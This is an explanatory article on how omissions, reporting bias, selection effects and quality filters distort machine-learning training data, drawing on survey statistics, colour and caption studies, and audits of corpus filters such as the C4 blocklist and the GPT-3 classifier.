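# Omissions, selection effects and social desirability in machine-learning training data

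## From events and opinions to training text

A language model, a program that predicts text, learns mostly from things people have written. The text, or images with text, that a model learns from is called its training corpus. A corpus can give a false picture of the world even when every sentence in it is true. Writers leave out what their readers already know, and they keep quiet about opinions that could get them fired. Other people then decide which writing to copy, which to discard and, later, which of a model's answers they like. Statisticians have studied similar problems in surveys for decades, and some of the vocabulary for describing these problems comes from them.

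Developers train chatbots in two stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict the text in the corpus, usually the next word from the words before it. This produces a base model, which continues text in the style of the corpus. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using example answers, human or automated ratings, and other rewards. An omission by writers and a bias among raters can produce the same odd answer, so anyone who wants to fix it has to know where it came from.

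### From a private view to a rated answer

The economist Timur Kuran gives an example in an interview, Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence*. Turkish state agencies once refused to hire women who wore headscarves. Some people saw that the rule was building up resentment but kept quiet, because opposing it would have made them look anti-Western and hostile to modernisation. Suppose a newspaper asks one of them, a civil servant, what she thinks of the rule. She can object to it, decline to comment, or praise it. Declining leaves her opinion out of the record, while praising the rule adds an opinion she does not hold.

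Kuran's term for the insincere praise is preference falsification. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes the definition from his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", where the private preference is what the person would express if there were no social pressure. Silence is self-censorship, which only takes opinions away. Social desirability bias is a broader tendency to give answers that others will approve of instead of accurate ones. It needs no political pressure, and it affects reports of fact as well as of opinion, as when someone tells a doctor that she drinks less than she does. (Survey researchers have special methods for sensitive questions, anonymity being the simplest.)

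It is hard to say how much falsified opinion ends up in writing. Econlib also reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, in which more than 80% said they had submitted classwork that misrepresented their views to align with their professors. This is some evidence that people falsify their opinions in writing, but the figure is a weak guide to how often they do, because the report is second-hand and students who misrepresent their views in essays may also do so in interviews.

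Reporting bias is people's tendency to mention the unusual and leave the obvious unsaid, even when they are not lying or nervous. As a result, how often something appears in text differs from how often it occurs in the world. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), a paper on colour in language models, traces this bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, roughly that a speaker should say as much as the listener needs and no more.

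All of these are examples of source distortion. This is a gap between the record and the world, or between what people say and what they think, that exists before anyone collects the data. Collection adds selection effects, which are differences between a sample and its population caused by how items came to be included. For the civil servant's comment to be collected, the newspaper has to publish it on an open web page, and a crawler, a program that copies pages by following links, has to find that page. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives it as an example of the very large, generic collections on which developers first train most language models. If the civil servant gives her real opinion only in a forum that requires a login, a crawler that follows public links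 cannot read it, and the opinion is left out at this stage.

The developer then applies a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which collected documents stay in the corpus. The filter may discard the page for reasons unrelated to headscarves, such as its length or style. In the last stage, rating, people compare two or more of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these records, called preference data, in post-training. If raters dislike answers that report objections to the rule, the assistant will give such answers less often, however many objections the corpus contains.

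### A simple model of the distortion

The steps up to the finished corpus fit in one formula. Let w be one of several possible states of affairs, such as a sheep being black. Let p(w) be its true share, a(w) the chance that someone states it when it occurs, and s(w) the chance that publication, crawling and filtering keep the statement. The share of w among the statements in the corpus is then

q(w) = p(w) a(w) s(w) / Σᵥ p(v) a(v) s(v),

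where the sum runs over all the possibilities v. If a and s have the same value for every possibility, they cancel and q equals p. Silence in itself therefore does no harm to the proportions. Uneven silence does. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, used a similar split for image labels: one part of their model estimated whether a thing was in the picture, another whether a person would think it worth mentioning.

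An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 10,000 sheep, 5% are black. People mention the colour of 40% of the black sheep and 1% of the white ones, and every mention reaches the corpus. The corpus then contains 200 mentions of black sheep (40% of 500) and 95 of white sheep (1% of 9,500). About 68% of the colour mentions are of black sheep, although only 5% of the sheep are black.

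Real phrase counts are even more lopsided. In a blog post, *language bias and black sheep* (2016), the computer scientist Hal Daumé reported that "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French, while in Korean "white sheep" leads by 1.5 to 1. Differences between national flocks can hardly explain that spread. Reporting bias doesn't explain all of it either, because many of the English hits are film references. These don't describe real sheep, so estimating how often people mention a sheep's colour would not correct for them.

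The formula also assumes that people who speak tell the truth. When people speak under pressure, it needs another term, a(v|w), for the chance that a person who holds view w states view v. The corpus share of v then becomes proportional to s(v) Σ_w p(w) a(v|w). Suppose that 60 of 100 officials privately oppose the headscarf rule and 40 support it. All 40 supporters state their support. Among the opponents, 30 stay silent, 20 praise the rule and 10 object. Objections then make up 10 of the 70 recorded statements, or 14%. If the 20 had also stayed silent, objections would have made up 20%. Falsification distorts the record more than silence does because it adds statements to the other side, and nothing in the text marks them as insincere.

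### Why more text of the same kind does not close the gap

Pretraining pulls a model toward q. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the average of −log m(x) over texts x drawn from the corpus distribution q, where m(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. Subtract from this the error of a model that reproduces q exactly, and what remains is

Σₓ q(x) log [q(x) / m(x)],

a quantity that is never negative and equals zero only when m and q are the same. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the best next-word predictor is also the model that matches q. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining in the same terms, and add that a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data. The true share p appears nowhere in the objective. In contexts where the corpus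 simply names a sheep's colour, the ideal base model from the example would put 68% on "black", and it would be right to do so, given what pretraining rewards.

There are therefore two gaps between a base model and the world. The first is between the model and the corpus distribution, q, and more text narrows it. This gap can be wide for rarely stated facts. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even when the corpus contains no errors. The second gap is between q and the world's distribution, p, and more text written and collected in the same way does not narrow it. Post-training can move a model away from q, and does remove some common misconceptions, but the result then depends on which answers raters prefer and other rewards reinforce.

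Survey errors can sometimes be measured against accurate figures that become available later. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The largest, which recruited through Facebook, gathered about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. An Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post and given tablets if they had no internet at home, stayed within 4.2 points of the official figures. At one stage, the Facebook survey estimated the national rate no more accurately than a random sample of ten people would have.

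Their explanation rests on an identity. The error of a sample average equals ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ, where N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample, σ the spread of the answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With roughly 255 million adults, 250,000 responses and an evenly split population, a correlation of just 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points. A larger n does not reduce the error if every group becomes more likely to respond in the same proportion, because ρ grows enough to offset the smaller square-root term.

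The designers of the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that big surveys do not solve every problem but objected to judging a survey by one number. They argued that the correlation measure accounts only for sampling error, and that a survey that gets the national level wrong may still be useful for following trends or deciding which regions need resources. This is fair in general, and it applies to text too, since a skewed corpus can support a comparison if the skew is the same on both sides. But the argument did not quite hold for vaccine uptake, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, which distorted the trend as well. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar problem in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 points, against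 14 points in one with 2,700.

### What reweighting can recover

If the mention rates are known, the original numbers of sheep in the example can be calculated from the mentions. Dividing the 200 black mentions by 0.40 gives 500 black sheep, and dividing the 95 white mentions by 0.01 gives 9,500 white sheep. Calculating the share of black sheep from the mentions requires only the ratio of the two rates. The odds of black among mentions are 200 to 95, or about 2.1. A black sheep is 40 times as likely to be mentioned as a white one, so the odds of black among the sheep are 2.1 divided by 40, or about 0.053, which is a share of 5%.

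Usually nobody knows the ratio. Someone who knows only that people mention black 10 to 100 times as readily as white can still divide by both figures and find that the true share is between about 2% and 17%. That interval is wide, but it excludes 68% and any other majority of black sheep. Better knowledge of how people talk about sheep would narrow it, but more mentions would not.

Medicine has a working version of this approach. Hospitals train prediction models on the patients they see, and these models can perform poorly elsewhere. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, was trained on records from three healthcare systems and drew criticism for poor performance after its national deployment. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) compute an upper bound on such a model's expected error in the whole population. They do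 not try to compute its actual performance, because developers seldom know everything that brings a patient into the data.

The calculation applies two weights to each patient's error. The first corrects for causes of selection, such as income, whose distribution is available for both the hospital and the wider population. The second corrects for causes, such as disability, for which population records give only averages and variances. For these, the method uses the value of the missing cause that makes the patient's features and outcome most probable, and scales the error up accordingly. If the assumptions hold, the average of the adjusted errors is at least as large as the true population error.

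Liu and colleagues simulated hospital-like selection among 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large US research programme, where they could compare each estimate with the true error. The ceiling was at or above the true error in 97% of their tests, compared with 82% for the next best method, weighting on the fully observed causes alone. This comparison somewhat favours the ceiling, because the other methods aim at the true error itself and so will sometimes fall below it. A second test, which was harder to design in the ceiling's favour, used real records from a single hospital. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the ceiling came close to the error the models made on All of Us participants.

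The method assumes that every combination of characteristics and outcomes in the population has some chance of appearing in the sample, a condition statisticians call common support. When a small sample lacked it, the supposed upper bound could fall below the true value. Text can violate this assumption. In the sheep example, suppose some sheep are spotted but nobody ever mentions it. Then a(spotted) and q(spotted) are both zero, and the corpus would look the same whether 1% or 60% of sheep were spotted. Reweighting can't correct this because it only multiplies statements that exist.

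A model may still infer some unstated facts from other text. People rarely call an individual sheep white, but they sometimes write about sheep in general. A reader of Daumé's post found 64 search results for "most sheep are white" and 2 for "most sheep are black", and neither of those two asserted it. A model that matches q can still make such inferences because q covers whole texts, and the words that follow a direct question about sheep can differ from those in stories about one. Adam Kalai, commenting on *language bias and black sheep*, noted that even word2vec, an early method that turns words into lists of numbers, placed "sheep" closer to "white" than to "black" after training on news. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), a later study of colour, likewise suggests that very large text-only models overcome some kinds of reporting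 bias.

How well models infer what text leaves unstated depends on the kind of fact. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) gave five models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence in each pair the models rated as more probable. The models almost always rated a teacher buying a laptop as more probable than a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was less likely, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. This is roughly what one would expect if text makes clear what can happen but is a poor guide to how often it happens. The newest of those models dates from 2023, so the results don't show how large the weakness is today.

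Current models have become much better at carrying a fact from one language to another, but this helps only if someone has written the fact down. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models in English and four Nigerian languages on facts about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. When the questions were in a Nigerian language, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of the British and American knowledge they showed in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. Averaged over the models, accuracy on British and American facts was 22 to 24 points lower in Yoruba than in English. On Nigerian facts it was only 9 points lower, because accuracy in English was already low and had less room to fall.

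## Obvious facts that texts and captions leave out

People write about murder more often than breathing, although breathing is far more common. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme looked up phrases in a table of counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". People wrote about somebody's eyes 18 million times and about somebody's spleen 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both.

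Many programs then gathered general knowledge by counting statements and accepting the frequent ones. This can produce serious errors. US statistics for 2006 list 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text contained 269,158 mentions of motorcycle crashes and 603,933 of plane crashes. Plane crashes therefore got about 2,700 times as many mentions per crash, compared with a ratio of 40 in the invented sheep example. The estimate is crude, because the web text also covers other years and countries, and one famous crash can attract thousands of mentions. But taken at face value, the counts would wrongly suggest that plane crashes are more common than motorcycle crashes.

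Gordon and Van Durme explain most of this by Grice's maxim of quantity. People don't usually mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow, because the listener already assumes it. They add that people talk about what matters to them. Reports of a forest fire mention the homes destroyed but seldom the chipmunks killed, and a scratch on someone's left arm goes unmentioned even though it is unusual. People also mention common things they care about. "Brown hair" appears more often than "red hair", though the gap is much smaller than in the population. Correcting the counts would therefore take more than a simple rule that rare things get more mentions.

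Some obvious facts appear in text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A program that counts explicit statements misses these clues, but a language model might pick them up.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on small early models. They compared how often people blink, eat, die and so on with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to the matching verbs. All three models' scores were further from the real frequencies than raw counts of the phrases in text were, largely because the models exaggerated rare events. The test is slightly unfair, because a model's score for a word isn't meant to estimate how often something happens. Shwartz and Choi also tried using disappointed expectations, like the glass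 that didn't break, to help models choose between two possible outcomes of an event. This usually made the models less accurate. The models linked onions with watering eyes, but the word "not" had little effect on their predictions.

### The colour of bananas

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Testing whether a model has learned this distortion requires a record of colours that does not share it. Shwartz and Choi hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences and asked models to restore them, but in that data too, the most common colour for a banana is green. Further training on such sentences raised the larger BERT model's accuracy from 56% to 70%, though some of that gain may have come from learning which colours Wikipedia tends to mention. Shwartz and Choi acknowledged this problem with their data, in which the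 answers counted as correct included "blue" for cats.

*The World of an Octopus* avoided this problem by asking people directly. For its dataset, CoDa, crowdworkers saw the names of 521 common objects and rated, from 1 to 5, how often each object comes in each of 11 colours. Someone who is asked about the colour of bananas has no reason to leave out yellow. The ratings are still beliefs and not measurements, but counting colours in photographs would have introduced the biases of photo collections and problems with lighting.

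The text counts were consistent with reporting bias. In the digitised books, a colour word came before the name of a single-coloured object, such as a carrot, in 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for things that come in any colour, such as shirts. The paper then tested 14 text-only versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Their colour rankings had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the text counts, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings. On single-coloured objects, the best model named the right colour 43% of the time, no better than picking the colour that most often precedes the noun in books.

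The paper also gives some weight to the models' weaker correlations on single-coloured objects. These differences are small, and a ranking of 11 colours for a carrot depends mostly on the order of ten colours that carrots hardly ever have. The gap between 0.63 and 0.40 is better evidence that the models had learned colours as text describes them.

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to shape, material, size and which objects appear together, and found that the larger models of the time were not consistently better. The kind of text made more difference. Labels that people had attached to objects in photographs gave the same main colour as CoDa for 80% of single-coloured objects, against 36% for Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, the most common colour for a penguin is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of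 a species. A version of BERT trained on image captions alone, without the images, also did better than the ordinary one.

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* tested larger models. Liu and colleagues gave the CoDa questions to three families of text models, T5, GPT-3 and PaLM, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. For each object, they used a prompt such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of the 11 possible answers. With five solved examples in the prompt, PaLM's accuracy rose from 44% at 8 billion parameters to 58% at 62 billion and 65% at 540 billion. Picking the most common colour in books scored 36%. On single-coloured objects, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models reached 82% and 81%, and some of their remaining errors were debatable. For instance, PaLM's answer that mangoes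 are yellow was marked wrong because the crowdworkers had favoured orange.

The largest models also followed the text less closely. The smallest PaLM model correlated more closely with the book counts (0.62) than with people (0.53), while the largest correlated more closely with people (0.66) than with the book counts (0.60). The book counts are only a stand-in for the training corpora, which may have had different proportions. Still, comparisons within the PaLM family are fairly well controlled, and they clearly suggest an effect of size.

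On a test of the colours of 521 objects, the largest PaLM model scored 43% with no examples in the prompt and 64% with one. One example can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of objects, so the model must already have had much of that knowledge. A wrong answer to a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the model.

Liu and colleagues did not establish where this knowledge came from. They suggest that large models may draw on longer passages, or may learn that "most" goes with typical colours. Changing "most" to "few" in the prompt cut GPT-3's accuracy on typical colours from 56% to 23%, so the word did matter. Other work also suggests that language holds much indirect information about colour. Many people blind from birth associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do, and *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and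 Lupyan, 2025) found the same associations in the statistics of language. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4 to rate how well 71 shades go with various concepts, and found that its ratings correlated strongly with human ones. One possible source of this knowledge is the code of web pages, where exact colour codes sit close to ordinary descriptions. The experiments did not vary GPT-4's training data, so they can't show which parts of it mattered.

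### What people leave out of captions

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so one might expect the image to supply whatever the writer left out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that for some kinds of information it does not. They used Grice's maxims and related work in linguistics to predict four things that caption writers would omit:

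- **Position.** "A cat and a dog" is more natural than "a cat left of a dog", which gives one animal undue importance and leaves it unclear whose left is meant.
- **Number.** "A group of cats" is less work than "six cats", and readers seldom care about the difference.
- **Negation.** Nobody looking at a cat and a dog writes that there are no parrots.
- **Time.** That a thrown ball will come down is too obvious to mention, and what happened before the picture is often unknown.

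To check this, they searched for keywords in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with accompanying text, and in three smaller datasets. They then read samples of 100 matches to see how many described the image, since "under" can also occur in "jeans under $25". By their estimate, only 0.1% of LAION captions describe position, although almost any photograph with two objects in it could have such a caption. Another 0.1% contain a relevant negation, 0.2% place the scene before or after something, and 1.7% give a count. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. The keyword lists were short, and the one for negation covered only "not" and "n't", so it would miss "a beach with no people". They did check samples for missed wording, however, and the search would have to have missed a great many captions for these descriptions to be common.

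In the next four tests, a model had to pick the right description of an image or count the objects in it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION alone, while the makers of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo added other public datasets. OpenAI has not made the training data for GPT-4o and o1 public.

| | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
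| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP (best of five sizes on each test) | 30.6 | 64.1 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP scored below chance on negation because it ignored the "not". When shown a red shirt, it tended to choose "a shirt that is not red". It did best, relative to chance, on counting, the most common of the four in LAION. That agrees with the hypothesis, but the counting images came from LAION, which may have raised its score. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

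### Why size helped with colour and not with captions

Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, amount of training data and number of examples processed. More computing power brought no improvement on position or time and very little on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would require several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help overall. Scores rose by four points on negation but fell on three of the tests. Kamath and colleagues take this as a sign that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but a result from one small model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

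These results seem to contradict the colour studies. One possible explanation is that the colour of bananas is a general fact, which a large enough model can infer from recipes, remarks about ripeness and sentences with "most" in them, even if few people write "yellow banana". Each caption test is about a particular photograph, and general text about cups and plates doesn't reveal whether this cup is to the left of this plate. The model has to learn what "left of" looks like from examples that connect the words with the arrangement, and the captions may contain too few of these.

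Neither team tested this interpretation. Testing it directly would mean removing the indirect clues about colour from a corpus, training a large model on the rest and checking whether its advantage disappeared. Kamath and colleagues give a related reason for leaving colour out of their study. Black shoes and a black horse share something visible, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

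OpenCLIP's trouble with spatial relations may also come partly from its training method. The model learns by matching each image to its own caption among many others. If the caption is "a dog left of a bench", the dog and the bench are usually enough to find the right image, so the model can make the match without using "left of". Larger models trained in the same way can do this too. If so, fuller captions would not fix this part of the failure.

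The models may also have been too small. Studies of small text models had found that size didn't help with colour, but results from larger models overturned that finding. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their trends might not hold at much larger scales. However, Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 98% on position, ahead of GPT-4o. Size can't explain that, so its training data or training method probably does, though its makers have not published enough to show which. The title's claim that scale can't overcome the problem is well supported for OpenCLIP over the range tested, but much less so for vision-language models in general.

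### Asking for the missing information

If people leave things out because nobody has asked for them, asking should help. Existing datasets already suggested this. Caption writers for COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, were told not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, and only 0.1% of its captions do. But the datasets also contain different pictures, so Kamath and colleagues tested four sets of instructions on the same 100 COCO photographs. Three came from existing datasets, including PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data. In the fourth, the researchers asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind under each set of instructions.

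| Kind of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | All four requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions call for counts and positions, and writers supplied more of both. Hardly anyone mentioned time until instructed to. When the minimum caption length was 50 words instead of 8, counts and positions became about twice as common, but negation and time did not appear at all. The experiment is small, but the increases from 2 to 52 and from 2 to 44 are too large to be chance. They are also evidence against the idea that these things are just hard to put into words.

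Unlike reweighting, changing the instructions can get people to write the missing statements, even about the spotted sheep that nobody mentions. For CoDa, people supplied the missing information about colour using a rating scale instead of captions.

There is less evidence that this improves models. The researchers could not afford to collect a large training set with their new instructions, so they approximated one for counting, using counting examples from an existing set of questions about images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in their new captions. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of training on data with only 6.9% counting. The paper elsewhere reports 48.9% for the original model, so differences of about a point mean little. The test shows that more counting data helps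 a little, but not that captions written to the new instructions would work as well. It also leaves out negation and time, where the instructions had changed the writing most.

The instructions could also introduce distortions. Ordinary captions rarely contain a negation, and a model trained on captions where half contain one might start remarking on absent things. Of the countless things absent from a photograph, writers will probably mention ones they expected to see. That could be useful, since "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them, but it is not a neutral sample of what is absent. Asking writers what happens next invites guesses, so a model would learn what people expect and not necessarily what happened.

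The larger difficulty is that someone has to notice what is missing before they can ask for it, and then pay people to write it. That is feasible for thousands of captions but not for the two billion in LAION. Having a model write them is cheaper, but can bring back the same omissions. GPT-4 generated much of the data for LLaVA-1.5, with instructions to include counts and positions. Numbers appeared in 12.4% of the examples, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% contained a genuine count of something in the image. Many of the rest were wrong, as were some of the positions, with "left" where it should have been "right".

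Human writers can only describe what is in the picture. Most of the counts in the experiment were of two objects, partly because few photographs showed more than two of anything. Teaching a model to count higher would therefore take different photographs as well as different instructions.

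## Quality filters and whose writing they keep

Some things are missing from training data because nobody wrote them down, and others because a crawler never copied them from the web or a filter removed them. Omissions of the second kind lower s in the formula from the first section, the chance that publication, crawling and filtering keep a statement. If a filter discards one group's writing more often than another's, the corpus will under-represent that group even when both write equally freely.

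### From crawled pages to a corpus

Common Crawl's crawler started from a list of web addresses that members of the public helped to compile in 2008, and it reaches other pages from there. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the resulting monthly snapshots are not a random sample of the web. They lean towards wikis, news sites and blogs, and heavily towards English. (The news sites include state-controlled ones, which the next section covers.)

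Developers then cut the archive down in several steps. A language identifier predicts each page's language and removes pages in unwanted languages. Simple rules remove very short or repetitive pages, and blocklists remove pages that contain certain words. Finally, a classifier scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good, and the developers discard most of the low-scoring pages.

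Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran published filters on a random sample of Common Crawl to measure how much text survives. The sample contained about 670 million tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. An English-language filter alone kept 28% of the text, a filter against repetition kept 45%, and one that looks for common English words such as "the" and "of" kept 50%. A fuller set of such rules, based on the RefinedWeb corpus, kept 13%. Adding deduplication and a quality classifier, as in the DCLM-Baseline corpus, left 2.1%, about a sixth of the text that had passed all the other steps.

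Even language identification can remove text that a developer wants. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They took each owner's interests, occupation and location from that page and ran the filters on another page from the same site. One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained so many product and place names that CLD2 misjudged them. The study probably understates the problem, because it included only pages that a different identifier had already rated as likely English.

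Filtering may leave very little text in smaller languages. Ziems and colleagues report that mC4, a corpus covering 101 languages, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers. Filtering can't fully explain the gap, since people also publish far less in Javanese.

### The C4 blocklist

Google researchers built C4, an English corpus, from Common Crawl for their model T5. They removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms, whatever the context. Dodge, Sap and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and found that the list disproportionately removed African American English. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the audit also showed that such lists remove harmless writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators.

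Counts in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) suggest how large the effect is. The blocklist removed about 30 million of the roughly 395 million documents that C4 would otherwise contain, or 8%. Of the 447,032 documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American, the blocklist removed 166,428, or 37%. The classifier makes many mistakes, as described below, but a gap this wide is hard to dismiss.

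Stranisci and colleagues ran the C4 list and three other toxicity filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those about transgender people and 49% of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 61% of those about women and 47% of those about men. These percentages differ from ordinary removal rates, because a group whose sentences seldom trigger any filter could still have a high percentage.

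Two students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong.

### How the GPT-3 filter worked

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and its filter is now mainly of historical interest, but many later developers used the same basic design. It worked in four steps:

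1. The developers gathered examples of good text: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. For contrast, they took random pages from Common Crawl.
2. They converted each page into numbers that record which words and phrases it contains.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights on a page to get a total z, and converts this into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The score estimates the probability that the page came from the good collection.
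4. They scored the crawled pages and chose among them at random, with better odds for pages with higher scores.

This procedure gives a page a high score if its words are more typical of Wikipedia, books and popular links than of the web in general. It does not check whether the page is accurate or well written.

It is rarely clear who wrote a web page, so it is hard to find out whose writing such a filter removes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, used school newspapers instead, because a school's location can be matched to census data. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high schools. The table shows their main estimates. The article estimates come from 10,000 opinion pieces, and the school estimates come from the average scores of 968 newspapers. Each estimate holds the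 other factors in the same analysis constant.

| Difference | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Articles** | |
| About Trump and the presidential election instead of food | +35 |
| About sport instead of food | +25 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Contains "I", "you" or similar pronouns | −5 |
| **Schools** | |
| In a wholly rural county instead of a wholly urban one | −7 |
| Share of adults with a degree 17 points higher | +1 |
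| Local home values twice as high | +1 |
| Four times as many students | +1 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

The school effects are individually small, but they add up. The estimates predict a gap of about 12 points between the newspapers of two otherwise similar schools. The higher-scoring school is in a wholly urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. The other is in a wholly rural county, in an area where 20% have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. But the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample also includes only schools that used one particular website template, which probably excludes the poorest and the richest.

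Topic makes a much larger difference than location. The school estimates do not control for topic, so some of the gap may arise because student newspapers in wealthier areas write more about national politics and less about school events. The filter would still reduce the amount of writing from poorer areas in the corpus, but it would be responding mainly to what students write about, not to how people in those areas use English.

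Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. About 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy scored no better than 7,700 from outlets with low ratings. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question, and essays about advertising scored especially high. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. The filter could tell professional-sounding prose on public affairs from the rest of the web, but it was nearly useless for telling true reporting from false.

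*AboutMe* supports the view that these classifiers respond largely to topic. Using the same replica, Lucy and colleagues found that discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of pages would remove 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% of those from estate agents'. Keeping only the top 10% would retain 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites. The topics that scored well depended on the examples of good text used in training. A classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to research and film, while one trained on pages popular on Reddit gave them to news and software.

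Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the quality models, but two other findings suggest that filters don't consistently favour the powerful. Individuals scored better than organisations on nearly all the filters, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. A country's scores also had no significant relationship with the size of its economy.

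### African American Language in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* looks in much more detail at a single variety of English, African American Language (AAL). AAL has its own grammatical rules and is spoken by many but not all African Americans, and by some other people. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually, and "he at home" leaves out the "is". Deas and colleagues compare AAL with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans that schools and newspapers treat as standard.

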